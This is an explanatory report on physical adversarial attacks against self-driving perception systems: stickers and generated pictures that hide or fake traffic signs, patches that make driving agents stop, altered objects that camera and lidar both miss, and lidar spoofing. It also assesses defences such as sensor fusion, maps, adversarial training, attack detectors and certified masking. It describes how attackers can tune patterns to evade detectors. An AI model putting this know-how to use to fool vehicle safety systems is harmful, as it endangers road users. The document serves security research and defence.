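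An attack that works 90% of the time at each moment therefore fails to hide the sign in about two approaches out of three. An attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there succeeds in most approaches even if it works only 10% of the time at each moment.

These formulas treat the moments as independent, but a pattern that fools the camera now will probably still fool it a fraction of a second later. If the attack worked either at every moment or at none, a 90% chance at each moment would mean a 90% chance overall for both kinds of attack. The true overall chance of hiding the sign is therefore probably between 35% and 90%.

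An attack's chance of success also varies with distance, which an average can conceal. For example, an attack that always fails in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half has an average success rate of 50%. If it hides a real sign, the car will always have stored that sign before the attack begins to work, but if it creates a false sign, the car will always store it.

The researchers applied their formulas to three hiding attacks, using success rates they had measured on printed signs with full access to the model. The formulas lowered the average rates from 57%, 87% and 48% to 7%, 45% and 5%. When the researchers transferred one of the three methods to other models, they estimated a success rate of 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for faking one. Tencent Keen Security Lab had similarly found that, with a Tesla, lane lines were easier to fake than to erase.

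However, memory can't fully explain the results on the four cars, because the attacks fooled only one car, which remembered signs, and failed on the only car that didn't remember them. Many of the patterns probably failed because they didn't transfer to the cars' software.

The low speed may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 at 30 mph. If the car needs a second to store a sign, it gets about 22 chances on the slow approach and about 4 on the fast one. An attack that has a 90% probability of working each time would then hide the sign throughout about 10% of slow approaches but 66% of fast ones.

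When a driving system remembers the signs it detects, a defence against hiding attacks has to reveal the sign only once during the approach, but a defence against false signs must work at every moment.

### False signs on production cars

If this reasoning is right, false signs should work well on commercial systems, and a test published in November 2025 found that they did. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* describes using an image generator to make pictures that resemble graffiti or advertising but that software reads as a traffic sign. The test covered one car from each of two leading brands, which the paper does not name.

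One picture was meant to look like a 5 km/h speed limit sign to the software, and the other like a "children crossing" sign. The car drove past each picture ten times, with the picture either straight ahead or to the side, while a researcher in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, the team moved the car away from the site to clear its memory. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs, although the researchers had no access to the cars' software.

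This is much stronger evidence of a weakness in cars on sale than the two successes out of 30, but it covers only two cars, two types of sign and one sunny afternoon. The pictures may also be more conspicuous than the researchers intended, since only 41% of the people they surveyed thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. The figure for older attacks that people didn't mistake for real signs was lower still, between 12% and 18%.

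As in the tests on four cars, the researchers recorded only what the display showed. A false 5 km/h limit is a nuisance if the car only displays it, but dangerous if the car brakes for it on a fast road. They then used a simulator to test how a self-driving system would react to a false stop sign. The simulated car stopped for the new picture in all ten runs and never for any of the older designs.

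The difference was mainly a matter of range. In a separate outdoor comparison, a detector recognised the new picture from up to 30 metres away, but recognised one of the older designs only from about 15 metres. A false sign may need to fool a car only once, but it has to do so early enough for the car to react, and a moving car has little time left at 15 metres.

### When other code overrules the model

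Signs are a fairly simple case because the software only has to recognise them and respond. Steering involves more code, some of which can cancel a bad decision by the neural network. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on three driving agents, which are complete programs that turn sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. The agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, had all competed on a public leaderboard run with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

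All three agents use camera images. The researchers assumed an attacker with full access to the neural network but not to the rest of the agent's code. They placed patterned patches in a simulated town and left the agents unchanged. Their two goals were to make the car stop for no reason and to make it steer out of its lane or miss a turn. The study reports whether each attack worked, but not a success rate for each agent.

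The stopping attack worked on all three agents. The researchers ran it three times with TCP and got the same result each time. A patch of random noise had no effect, and neither did a patch designed without allowing for the simulator's lighting. The researchers switched off lighting effects on the patch, which a real attacker could not do.

The steering attack failed at first. On a straight road, the patch was meant to send the car into the oncoming lane. At a right turn, it was meant to make the car carry straight on. The patches did fool the neural networks in TCP and NEAT, but the cars still drove correctly. (The detailed steering results cover only these two agents.)

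In both agents, the network doesn't turn the wheel directly. It predicts a short series of points for the car to follow, and two further pieces of code can affect the result:

- A GPS rule compares the predicted points with the next position on the planned route. If they point too far away from it, the agent steers towards the route instead.
- A controller converts the chosen direction into a steering command. It takes into account the current error, how the error has built up and how fast it is changing, so a brief change in the network's output may have little effect on the wheel.

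The researchers turned off the GPS rules to find out which piece of code was protecting the car. TCP then left its lane, as the attacker intended, but NEAT still made the turn correctly, probably because of its controller. When the researchers replaced the network's output with a constant left turn, the GPS rules alone kept the car in its lane. The car left the lane when they also turned off the rules.

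The rule that checks direction didn't block the stopping attack, because a stationary car isn't heading in the wrong direction.

The GPS rules have limits too. Wong and colleagues calculated that the rules make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town, so an attack might work in up to 70%. Earlier research found that the rules can also cause mistakes in ordinary driving.

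Sun and colleagues hijacked TCP and one other model in the same simulator, using a screen on the back of another vehicle. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the screen stays in view much longer than a patch on the road and, unlike with the patch, the attacker can keep changing it. Wong and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that simple rules can defeat a fixed patch, but not that they can defeat an attacker who keeps adjusting the attack.

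### Driverless fleets, determined attackers and newer models

None of these studies tested a driverless taxi. The production cars were all driver-assistance vehicles, and the manuals and websites for the four tested in the 30 combinations mention no sensor other than a camera for reading signs. Waymo was giving more than 150,000 driverless rides a week when UC Irvine announced that study. Like the Tesla sticker test result, the 97% success rate and the 28 failures can't be applied directly to a driverless taxi, which runs different software and may have more ways to catch a false sign.

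The research as a whole has the same gap. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception published between 2019 and 2025, and found that few examined systems that combine several kinds of sensor. They also listed limited real-world testing and short evaluations among the main weaknesses.

An average over many cars can also understate the threat from a determined attacker. The 6.7% figure applies to someone who puts up a published pattern without knowing which car will pass. An attacker who wants to fool one particular model could obtain that car and try patterns in private until one worked. Two of the six patterns worked on the most vulnerable function in the study, and testing all the signs on one car took just over two hours. If a fleet runs identical software, a pattern that fools one of its cars will probably fool the others.

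Such an attacker could also design an attack for the whole driving system. Wang and colleagues' redesign raised the violation rate from zero to about 70% in simulation, but the 2025 test of hiding attacks on production cars used the older methods. It is therefore unclear how well a redesigned hiding attack would work on a car on sale, and this is probably the most important open question about stop signs.

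Newer driving models may not use the separate detectors that most of these attacks target. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) designed patches to attack driving systems built on models that process both images and text. The patches changed the perception and planning outputs of these models, including commercial ones, but this result is for models, not cars. Heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs* reports that the written signs Burbano and colleagues tested worked much better on some models than on others. Those tests used simulation and model vehicles.

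Other hardware tests published in 2026 were also small in scale. Sun and colleagues used a small model car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) used two small research vehicles travelling at one to two metres per second, each steering with a single camera. False lane lines from a projector pulled the vehicles well off course, but they had no other sensors to check the camera against and no special defences. Most of the other attacks in that study required access to the vehicle's software.

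Researchers rely on simulators and small vehicles largely because of cost and safety. At USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025), researchers at Waseda University in Japan and their colleagues noted that recent studies had found differences between simulated and physical results. They proposed a way to build a full-size test car from open-source driving software and a vehicle that accepts electronic commands. Such a car would let researchers see both what the perception model outputs and how the wheels move, which they can't do with a sealed commercial system.

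## How much protection do extra sensors, maps and cross-checks give?

Most of the cars and models that these attacks fooled relied on cameras alone. A driverless taxi usually has lidar, radar and a detailed map as well. The extra equipment helps against a trick that affects only the camera. It helps much less against an object that several sensors miss for the same reason, and hardly at all against an altered speed limit sign, because only the camera can read the number.

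### Duplicate sensors, different sensors and separate software

Engineers use "redundancy" for several different arrangements. A car may carry duplicate sensors, such as two forward cameras. If mud covers one, the other still works, but a misleading sticker will appear in both pictures, and similar software will misread both. A car may also combine different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a lidar. The lidar measures distance, so a pattern of colours that misleads the camera leaves the lidar's measurements unchanged.

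Independent software channels give more protection. Each channel has its own sensors and perception model, and another part of the system compares the channels' results. A camera and a lidar that feed a single neural network don't count as two channels, because if that network is wrong, there is no second result to compare with the first.

Two cameras don't necessarily provide even a spare. In a stereo pair, software works out distance by comparing the two pictures, so it needs both:

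distance = f × B / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras, and d is the number of pixels an object shifts between the two pictures. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres, an object 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels. If the software matches the wrong points and measures a shift of 20 pixels, it places the object at 15 metres.

Stripes can make depth software misjudge distance, because it can match one stripe with its neighbour. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a repeating pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem close enough to trigger automatic braking. A small pattern was enough, and the team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A fence can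 cause the same error without an attacker. The researchers developed corrections for the depth software and tested them in simulation and on a real vehicle.

Damage to one camera can also spoil a result that combines two. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers put a scratched glass cover over one half of a commercial stereo camera and left the other half clean, and the combined distance estimate was wrong. For safety purposes, a stereo pair is therefore more like one sensor with two parts that can fail than like two separate sensors.

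### One in a million, or fifty in a million

Suppose that two channels each miss an object once in 1,000 cases. If their misses are fully independent, the chance that both miss the same object is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that defeats both channels at once. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance of a joint miss becomes

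0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051, or 51 in a million.

The joint rate is about fifty times higher, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of it, at 50 joint misses in a million, so a third channel with the same weakness would barely help. Reducing the shared part from 5% to 1% would bring the rate down to about 11 in a million. A manufacturer therefore gains more from finding out what its channels have in common than from adding another one.

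Systems that check each other may have a lot in common. Two perception models may have learned from the same recorded drives, and two sensors may share a power supply, an estimate of the car's position or a clock. In an attack called DejaVu, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues delayed some sensor data so that the camera and lidar described slightly different moments, which severely degraded the combined perception. DejaVu is a hacking attack through the car's internal network rather than a physical change, but an ordinary timing fault could have a similar effect.

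The 5% in this example is a share of accidental misses. Few of the objects a car ordinarily meets will trigger the shared cause, but an attacker can search for one that does and put it in the road. The joint miss rate for that object may be close to 100%, however well the two channels perform in ordinary driving.

### What the software does when sensors disagree

Early fusion merges raw data or simple features from the sensors before a network detects objects. Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor's data and then combines the results. Many recent models use mid-level fusion, which passes each sensor's data through part of a network before merging it.

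Late fusion makes disagreements between sensors visible. For example, the lidar list might contain an object 30 metres ahead that is missing from the camera list. Engineers can write an explicit rule for that case, and Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that such rules are easier to debug than a neural network and can include fixed safety measures. Early fusion doesn't produce separate lists. The network has learned how much weight to give each sensor and produces one answer with no record of a conflict.

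Any explicit rule involves a choice between two kinds of attack.

| The car accepts an object if | To hide a real object, an attacker must fool | To create a false object, an attacker must fool |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors detects it | Both sensors | One sensor |
| Both of two sensors detect it | One sensor | Both sensors |
| At least two of three sensors detect it | Two sensors | Two sensors |

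The top rule makes collisions less likely but needless braking more likely, and the middle rule does the opposite. Two sensors can't protect well against both, which is the main argument for a third.

A learned rule may rely on one sensor far more than its designers realise. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five open-source models that combine a camera with radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distances. Using recorded drives, they degraded the camera images with eight kinds of blur and distortion and, in separate tests, corrupted the radar data in three ways, always leaving the other sensor's data intact.

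Moderate damage to the camera images made the five models perform very badly, even though the radar data was undamaged. Damage to the radar data mattered much less, but a sensor with so little influence on the answer can't correct it either. These were research models, and blurring a whole image is a cruder disturbance than a sticker. Still, a list of the sensors on a car doesn't tell us whether the radar would ever override the camera.

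Thermal cameras can pick out warm bodies at night and in fog, when ordinary cameras struggle. But their software adjusts the contrast of the whole picture to bring out small differences in temperature, so a strong heat source in one place can change how everything else looks. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues tested three thermal cameras used in autonomous systems. Flaws in the contrast adjustment cut average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, by 50% for pedestrians, and by 45% in models that combined thermal and visible images, so adding visible images helped very little.

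The researchers also drove a real vehicle at up to 40 km/h. In the worst case the system missed pedestrians every time, and attempts to create false obstacles succeeded 91% of the time. The effects lasted for minutes after the attack ended. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of such attacks, notes that simple fusion software tends to rely on the thermal camera when the visible-light image is dark or washed out by glare, which effectively leaves the car with one sensor.

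### Objects that camera and lidar both miss

Cao and colleagues tested the usual argument for fusion, that an attacker can't fool every sensor at once. A sticker barely affects lidar because it changes an object's colour but not its shape, so they changed the shape, which alters both the camera's picture and the lidar's point cloud. They had a program adjust the surfaces of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, until both detectors missed them. The altered cone looked slightly worn or broken.

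Their targets were the fusion algorithms in two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. They ran four kinds of test:

- In 100 recorded street scenes, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time for each of three types of object.
- A lidar on a full-size vehicle detected an ordinary 75-centimetre cube in 84 of 99 frames, but an altered cube in only 1 of 108.
- On a miniature road with a real lidar and a phone camera, both sensors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions. At least one of them detected an ordinary cone at 19 of the 20.
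- In a simulator, a car running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs. It stopped for the ordinary cone every time.

The simulator's log showed that the camera and lidar software both missed the altered cone in every frame, so fusion had no detection of the cone to use. This is a deliberate common-cause failure, in which one altered object makes both systems fail.

Cao and colleagues never ran the whole attack on a real car, because of the cost and the danger. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the perception software, and they tested only fusion based on explicit rules, without radar. When they replaced their method with a trial-and-error search, it succeeded only 9% of the time. But objects designed for one fusion algorithm fooled others about 75% of the time, and the best defence they tried still let 66% of attacks through. They suggested adding radar or sensors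 mounted at other positions, but warned that an object's shape affects radar too.

Attackers may now have less need for full access to a car's software. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) used a language model to edit written descriptions of a pedestrian. Other software turned each description into a three-dimensional figure and inserted it into recorded camera and lidar data. The language model received only the detectors' final results and confidence scores, and it revised the description until both a camera detector and a camera-lidar detector missed the figure. They report high success rates. However, the figures existed only as data, and a car on sale doesn't show outsiders its confidence scores. The result is also worrying because the search stayed close to the shapes of real pedestrians, so the detectors may miss some real people even when there is no attack.

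Fooling one sensor can be enough if the false data is consistent with the other sensor's data. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied attacks that use a laser to add false points to a lidar's measurements. These attacks don't physically change the road, but they test the same fusion logic. When the false points were in an arbitrary place, where the camera detected nothing, fusion gave good protection without any special defence. Three of the fusion algorithms accepted the false object less than about 5% of the time.

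The researchers then placed the points in line with a real car, but nearer or farther away than it was. A single camera can't measure distance directly, so its picture of the car was consistent with the false points. They called this a frustum attack, after the widening slice of space that a box in the image could represent. All eight algorithms they tested were vulnerable, including five that combined camera and lidar. For most target cars between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one combination of settings produced a false object. This measure favours the attacker, since a real one couldn't try every combination on a passing car. The team used real hardware to show that it could place the points, but it did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the laser and the target moving.

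Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *WARNING* (2022) reported that the researchers thought full protection might require optical 3D sensing or data from nearby cars. Stereo cameras would give a distance to check against the lidar's. We now know that stripes can also mislead stereo cameras, but an attacker would have to make the camera and lidar errors agree, which is harder than causing either one.

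Lidar can also go wrong without a laser attack. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that mirror-like surfaces can make objects appear or disappear by redirecting the lidar's own beams. The researchers showed the effect on Autoware in simulation. Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* reports that tests of nine commercial lidars found weaknesses in both first-generation and later models.

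Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, of which only 7 tested attacks on sensor fusion, and some of those 7 interfered with just one sensor. Only 15 of the 48 included real-world tests. The review also found that researchers who had defeated a single sensor often recommended fusion as the remedy without testing it.

Khan and colleagues added their own combined attack, in which a camera and a lidar both report a pedestrian who isn't there. They simulated it by pasting a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded image and adding matching points to the lidar data. The detector reported the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car. They did not build devices to produce these signals, and they acknowledge that sunlight, distance and camera filters could interfere. They also describe the detector, PointPillars, as one that combines camera and lidar data,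 but Hallyburton and colleagues list it as using lidar alone. If it does use lidar alone, the camera half of the attack may have contributed nothing.

### Maps, past drives and people at a distance

A map can help a car catch errors about fixed features of the road. If the camera detects a lane bending into oncoming traffic and the map shows a straight road, one of them is wrong. The same is true if the camera misses a stop sign that is on the map, or detects a 5 km/h limit on a motorway. A map doesn't show whether a pedestrian, a parked lorry or a traffic cone is in the way, so it would not have helped against the altered cone.

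Records of past drives can serve as a more up-to-date map. Mobileye, the supplier whose older camera misread the taped speed limit sign, collects road data from many vehicles. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) explains that this data could expose a fake sign, because the system gives less weight to a sign that seems new and that other vehicles haven't followed. Much of the data comes from human drivers, and a sign that fools only software won't change how they drive. The check gets weaker as more of the traffic is automated. If the first few cars obey a false sign and their behaviour goes into the shared record, the record will support the mistake.

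Neither check can tell a false lane from a real change to the road. On the first morning of roadworks, the new yellow lines are correct, but the map and the paths of earlier drivers still show the old lane. A car that always follows the map may drive into the roadworks, but the map gives no protection if the car always follows its camera. Cones, barriers, workers, the path of the car in front or a notice from the road authority can help show which lane is correct. An attacker can imitate some of these, but each imitation makes the trick bigger and easier for people to spot.

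The map check also depends on the car's estimate of its own position, which many cars get by matching lidar measurements to landmarks. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) describes how someone could hide roadside reference areas from the lidar without touching the car. A car that has misjudged its position by a lane's width will compare the road with the wrong part of the map, and may then reject a correct lane line or accept a false one. Lidar, localisation and the map are therefore not three independent checks.

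Remote staff who looked at the camera picture would probably recognise stickers on the asphalt, but a car that hasn't detected a problem won't alert them. They can get a stopped car moving again, but they can't respond quickly enough to prevent a sudden swerve. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 70 metres in five seconds.

Remote staff can also be wrong about a changed road. In May 2021 a Waymo taxi could not handle traffic cones and stopped. Waymo said that a remote specialist had given the car incorrect guidance, and that it had operated safely until roadside assistance arrived (quoted in UC Irvine's *New Security Threat for Self-Driving Cars*, 2021).

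### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Companies disagree about whether a self-driving car needs more than cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its new cars in 2021 and launched its robotaxi service in 2025 with cars that rely on cameras. In August 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued on X that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because it's unclear which sensor the car should follow when their readings conflict with the cameras'.

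By contrast, the sixth generation of Waymo's system, announced in 2024, has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars with overlapping views. Amazon's Zoox uses the same three types of sensor and adds thermal cameras.

Mobileye has given perhaps the most direct answer to Musk's question. Ismail quotes an example from the company's blog in which the car must decide whether to brake. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them. If they disagree, it follows the lidar, which amounts to a two-out-of-three vote. Mobileye told Ismail that signs carrying written commands would be a concern only for a system that relied entirely on one AI model to see and drive. The company offered no test results with this description of its design. A vote also works only when all three sensors provide relevant data. Radar and lidar can help detect a solid object ahead, but they can't distinguish a sign that reads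 35 from one that reads 85.

Musk's objection has some merit. Zhou and colleagues' results show that adding a sensor can bring little benefit, and a badly tuned one will cause false alarms. But removing the second sensor removes only the disagreement. If the camera was wrong, the car makes the same mistake with no second sensor to reveal it. Camera-only designs can still check one camera against another, and each frame against earlier ones, which helps with glare or a dirty lens. However, these checks share the camera's basic weakness of having to infer distance from appearance.

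The difference between the two designs also depends on the attack. They are about equally vulnerable to false lanes and altered signs, where a good map probably helps more than a lidar. Measuring distance directly is a clear advantage against solid objects that a camera overlooks and flat pictures that look solid.

The best-known demonstration of that advantage is a March 2025 video by Mark Rober, an engineer and YouTuber. He drove a Tesla Model Y at a wall painted to look like the road ahead, and it crashed through, while a car fitted with lidar stopped. Critics replied that he had used Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver assistance, instead of its more advanced Full Self-Driving software, and that Autopilot seemed to switch off just before the impact. They also questioned his links with Luminar, which made the other car's lidar. When another YouTuber repeated the test with Full Self-Driving,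 an older Tesla failed to stop for the wall but a newer one stopped.

The video illustrates a real difference between the sensors, but it can't settle the dispute because it involved one wall, very few runs and a supervised driving system. A painted wall across a road is also not a small change. The most useful experiment would compare a camera-only driverless car with a multi-sensor one under the same conditions, but none of the attack studies described so far does this.

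### The cost of stopping whenever sensors disagree

If a car stopped whenever its sensors disagreed, even rare false alarms would cause many needless stops. Suppose it compares its sensors ten times a second and one comparison in a million gives a false alarm. It would then stop needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make about 360 such stops a day.

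Some of those stops would risk a rear-end collision. Even necessary emergency braking carries that risk, as Cao and colleagues point out.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the car react only to disagreements that last, for example, half a second. This filters out momentary glitches, but a car at 50 km/h travels another 7 metres before it reacts. They can also have the car respond gradually. When the camera and lidar disagree about something far ahead, the car can ease off and gather more data as it gets closer, then brake hard only if they still disagree near its stopping distance. This works less well for a false lane line, because the car may have under a second before it leaves its lane.

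Cross-checks can also give attackers something new to exploit. Hallyburton and colleagues examined a defence called CARLO, which looks for lidar points that seem to lie behind a detected object. Light shouldn't pass through a solid car, so if there are many such points, CARLO discards the object as a fake. The researchers found that an attacker could add false points behind a real car to make CARLO discard it. At 50 metres, this worked in at least 40% of cases. A check that only slows the car when fooled does less damage than one that makes it ignore a real obstacle.

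## Can a perception model be made, or proved, robust to physical changes?

No known method makes a perception model robust to every physical change. Training on attacked images helps mainly against similar attacks. Separate detectors can recognise attacks they were trained on, but someone who knows how a detector works can often design a pattern that evades it. Mathematical proofs hold whatever the attacker knows, but so far they cover only small patches on some images.

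### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, engineers add attacked images, with their correct labels, to the examples from which a model learns. The aim is to find the network settings θ that make this average as small as possible:

average over (x, y) of [ maximum over allowed δ of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

- x is a training image, and y is its correct label.
- δ is an alteration, such as a patch. The engineers decide which alterations to allow.
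- f is the model, and L measures how wrong its output is.

The maximum stands for the most damaging alteration. Finding it exactly would take too long, so the training software approximates it by running an attack for a few steps. It then adjusts the network towards the correct label and attacks again, because the old patch may no longer work on the adjusted network. With ten attack steps per image, this takes roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training. *IPG* (2025) describes methods that train a second network to produce the patches. *PBCAT* (2025) applies adversarial training to object detectors.

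Training on attacked signs usually lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary ones, because the model can rely less on patterns that are informative in normal images but easy for an attacker to change. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured the loss from a related method, which trains on signs with squares blanked out instead. ResNet-50, a standard network, read 99.2% of ordinary German traffic signs correctly after normal training and 97.9% after training on blanked-out signs, so its error rate more than doubled, from 0.8% to 2.1%.

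The benefit didn't carry over reliably to attack patches, which also cover part of a sign but add a misleading pattern. Under attack, the ResNet-50 trained on blanked-out signs classified 80.7% of signs correctly, against 76.6% for the normally trained one. A smaller network did worse with the same training, at 70.0% against 76.1%. Each network was trained only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

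Adversarial training has the same difficulty with changes it didn't include. *IPG* warns that training patches tend to have particular shapes and positions, so the model may resist only those. Training on square patches, for example, doesn't prepare a model for shadows. Tencent Keen Security Lab's lane tests on the Tesla suggested that training that protects against one kind of change may even make another more effective.

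A patch can also combine with image noise. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested five object detectors on photographs with a patch, and then with a patch and natural image noise. On a standard measure of detection quality, one detector, YOLO-v8, scored 36.7 out of 100 for unaltered photographs, 33.4 with the patch and 15.9 with both. Noise alone may account for much of the second drop. But a car has to detect objects in noisy images anyway, so a defence that works on clear pictures may do much worse at night or in rain.

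### Detecting suspicious images

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and adds software that checks whether its input looks attacked. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built a detector of this kind for driving systems with several cameras. They first tested the effect of disturbed camera images in the CARLA simulator. In the worst case, one system's driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell from 100 to about 0.1. Disturbing the images only about twice a second was enough to cause dangerous driving.

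The detector compares the left, centre and right camera images, whose views overlap, and then compares them with the previous set. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers, and further layers learn which combinations are normal. The detector then outputs either "normal" or one of three types of attack. It made no errors on 4,450 test samples, and each check took 0.16 milliseconds.

The absence of false alarms in this test doesn't establish a low enough false-alarm rate for a car. Only 1,780 of the samples were normal, and they were not independent because they came from a single simulated route. Even if they had been independent, zero false alarms would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 0.17%. At 20 checks a second, a rate of 0.17% would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds. An older detector in the same comparison, CyberDet, wrongly flagged 2.5%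 of the normal samples, which would mean a false alarm every two seconds at the same checking rate.

The test used the same three attacks the detector had trained on: blur caused by sound waves, electromagnetic interference with the camera, and false objects added digitally. Sahu and colleagues also tried general methods that look for any image unlike the normal ones. These recognised the blur but couldn't separate the other two attacks from normal images. The detector's perfect score on known attacks is therefore weak evidence that it would catch new ones.

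A sticker would probably be harder for this detector to catch than the three attacks, none of which was a sticker. Because a sticker is a real object, overlapping cameras all show it in the right place, and it moves through successive frames as it should. The images are therefore consistent, even though the model misreads them.

Other detectors check the model's outputs over time, for example by flagging an object labeled as a person that moves like a car. This can expose an attack that works from only a few angles. It is less useful against a steady error, such as the smooth drift that Ju and colleagues' camouflage produced.

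The car also has to respond when the alarm goes off. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that parks safely. But Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) point out in *PatchCleanser* that an attacker can trigger alarms on purpose, which they consider a particular problem for a car with no human driver to fall back on.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Sahu and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about their detector. They argued that adapting to it would be difficult because the attacker would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. That argument doesn't apply to a printed pattern, which an attacker can refine for weeks before using it.

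Adapting a pattern can be as simple as adding one term to the attacker's search:

new total = old total + μ × D

D is the detector's suspicion score for the altered image. The computer looks for a pattern that fools the driving model and keeps D low, and μ sets how much weight the second goal gets. In 2017 the researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods.

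Local gradients smoothing, a patch defence from 2019, shows how an apparently good result can fail. Attack patches often contain sharper changes of colour than the rest of a picture, so the defence smoothed such areas before the classifier processed the image. This worked against patches designed for an undefended classifier, but an attacker can include the smoothing in the search for a patch and keep only patterns that survive it. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) recounts that later experiments showed the defence was vulnerable.

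A useful test therefore has to give the attacker full knowledge of the defence and time to design around it. Even then, a failed attack may only mean that the testers didn't find the right one. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which researchers publish a defence, others break it, and a new defence follows.

### Proving that a small patch cannot change the label

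Certified robustness is meant to end this cycle by guaranteeing mathematically that a model's output cannot change under a stated class of alterations. PatchCleanser provides such a guarantee by covering parts of the image with blank squares, called masks. If a mask covers the whole of an attacker's sticker, the attacker can't influence what remains visible, and a good classifier can often still recognise the sign. The sticker's location is unknown, so the software tries enough mask positions to ensure that at least one covers it.

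Suppose an image is a strip of only six pixels showing a stop sign, and a sticker covers pixels 5 and 6. Masks two pixels wide fit in five positions. The software tries them one at a time, and the classifier might give these labels:

| Pixels under the mask | How much of the sticker is visible | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | All | Give way |
| 2–3 | All | Speed limit |
| 3–4 | All | Speed limit |
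| 4–5 | Half | Speed limit |
| 5–6 | None | Stop |

A majority vote would wrongly choose "speed limit", so the software tests each minority label by keeping the mask that produced it in place and adding every mask in turn as a second one.

- For "give way", the first mask is on pixels 1–2. Adding a mask on 5–6 removes the sticker and changes the label to "stop". The labels disagree, so the software rejects "give way".
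- For "stop", the first mask has already removed the sticker. The label stays "stop" wherever the second mask goes, so the software accepts it.

If no minority label passes, the software uses the majority label.

If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no sticker of the assumed size can make a wrong label win. Engineers can check this condition beforehand on a labelled image. In the first round, one mask covers the sticker and produces the correct label, so the labels can't all be wrong. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks also covers the sticker and produces a disagreement. The correct label always passes, because its first mask has already covered the sticker. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

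With 36 masks, a real image has 666 combinations to check, and it loses the certificate if the model mislabels any of them. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best version of PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of test images against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below the undefended model's.

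Traffic signs were much harder. A mask big enough to cover a patch can also cover the digits of a speed limit, and without them signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Saxena and colleagues found that PatchCleanser with a normally trained ResNet-50 certified only 4.8% of signs. They addressed this by training on blanked-out signs, which raised the figure to 60.0% for one square patch covering 2.4% of the image.

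| Result for ResNet-50 | Normal training | Training on blanked-out signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signs read correctly, without masking | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Ordinary signs read correctly, with masking | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Attacked signs read correctly, without masking | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Attacked signs read correctly, with masking | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Signs certified | 4.8% | 60.0% |

Compared with an ordinary undefended network, the combination of masking and special training lowers accuracy on normal signs by 5.5 percentage points and raises it on attacked signs by 9.1 points. It would therefore reduce the total number of errors only if more than about 38% of signs carried an attack patch. That total treats all errors as equally serious, which they aren't, since an attacker chooses which sign to alter. The test attack was fairly weak because it placed each patch at random and targeted the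 undefended network.

It is also unclear what the retrained network uses when the digits are covered. 30 and 50 signs have the same border, so the network may rely partly on details specific to the photographs in this collection.

### Finding an object when a patch covers part of it

PatchCleanser labels a picture that contains one main object. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to pictures with several labels, but a car also needs to know where each object is. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) adapts masking to locating objects. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs an ordinary object detector on the other, then does the reverse. It merges the results from all 120 masked images with those from the original.

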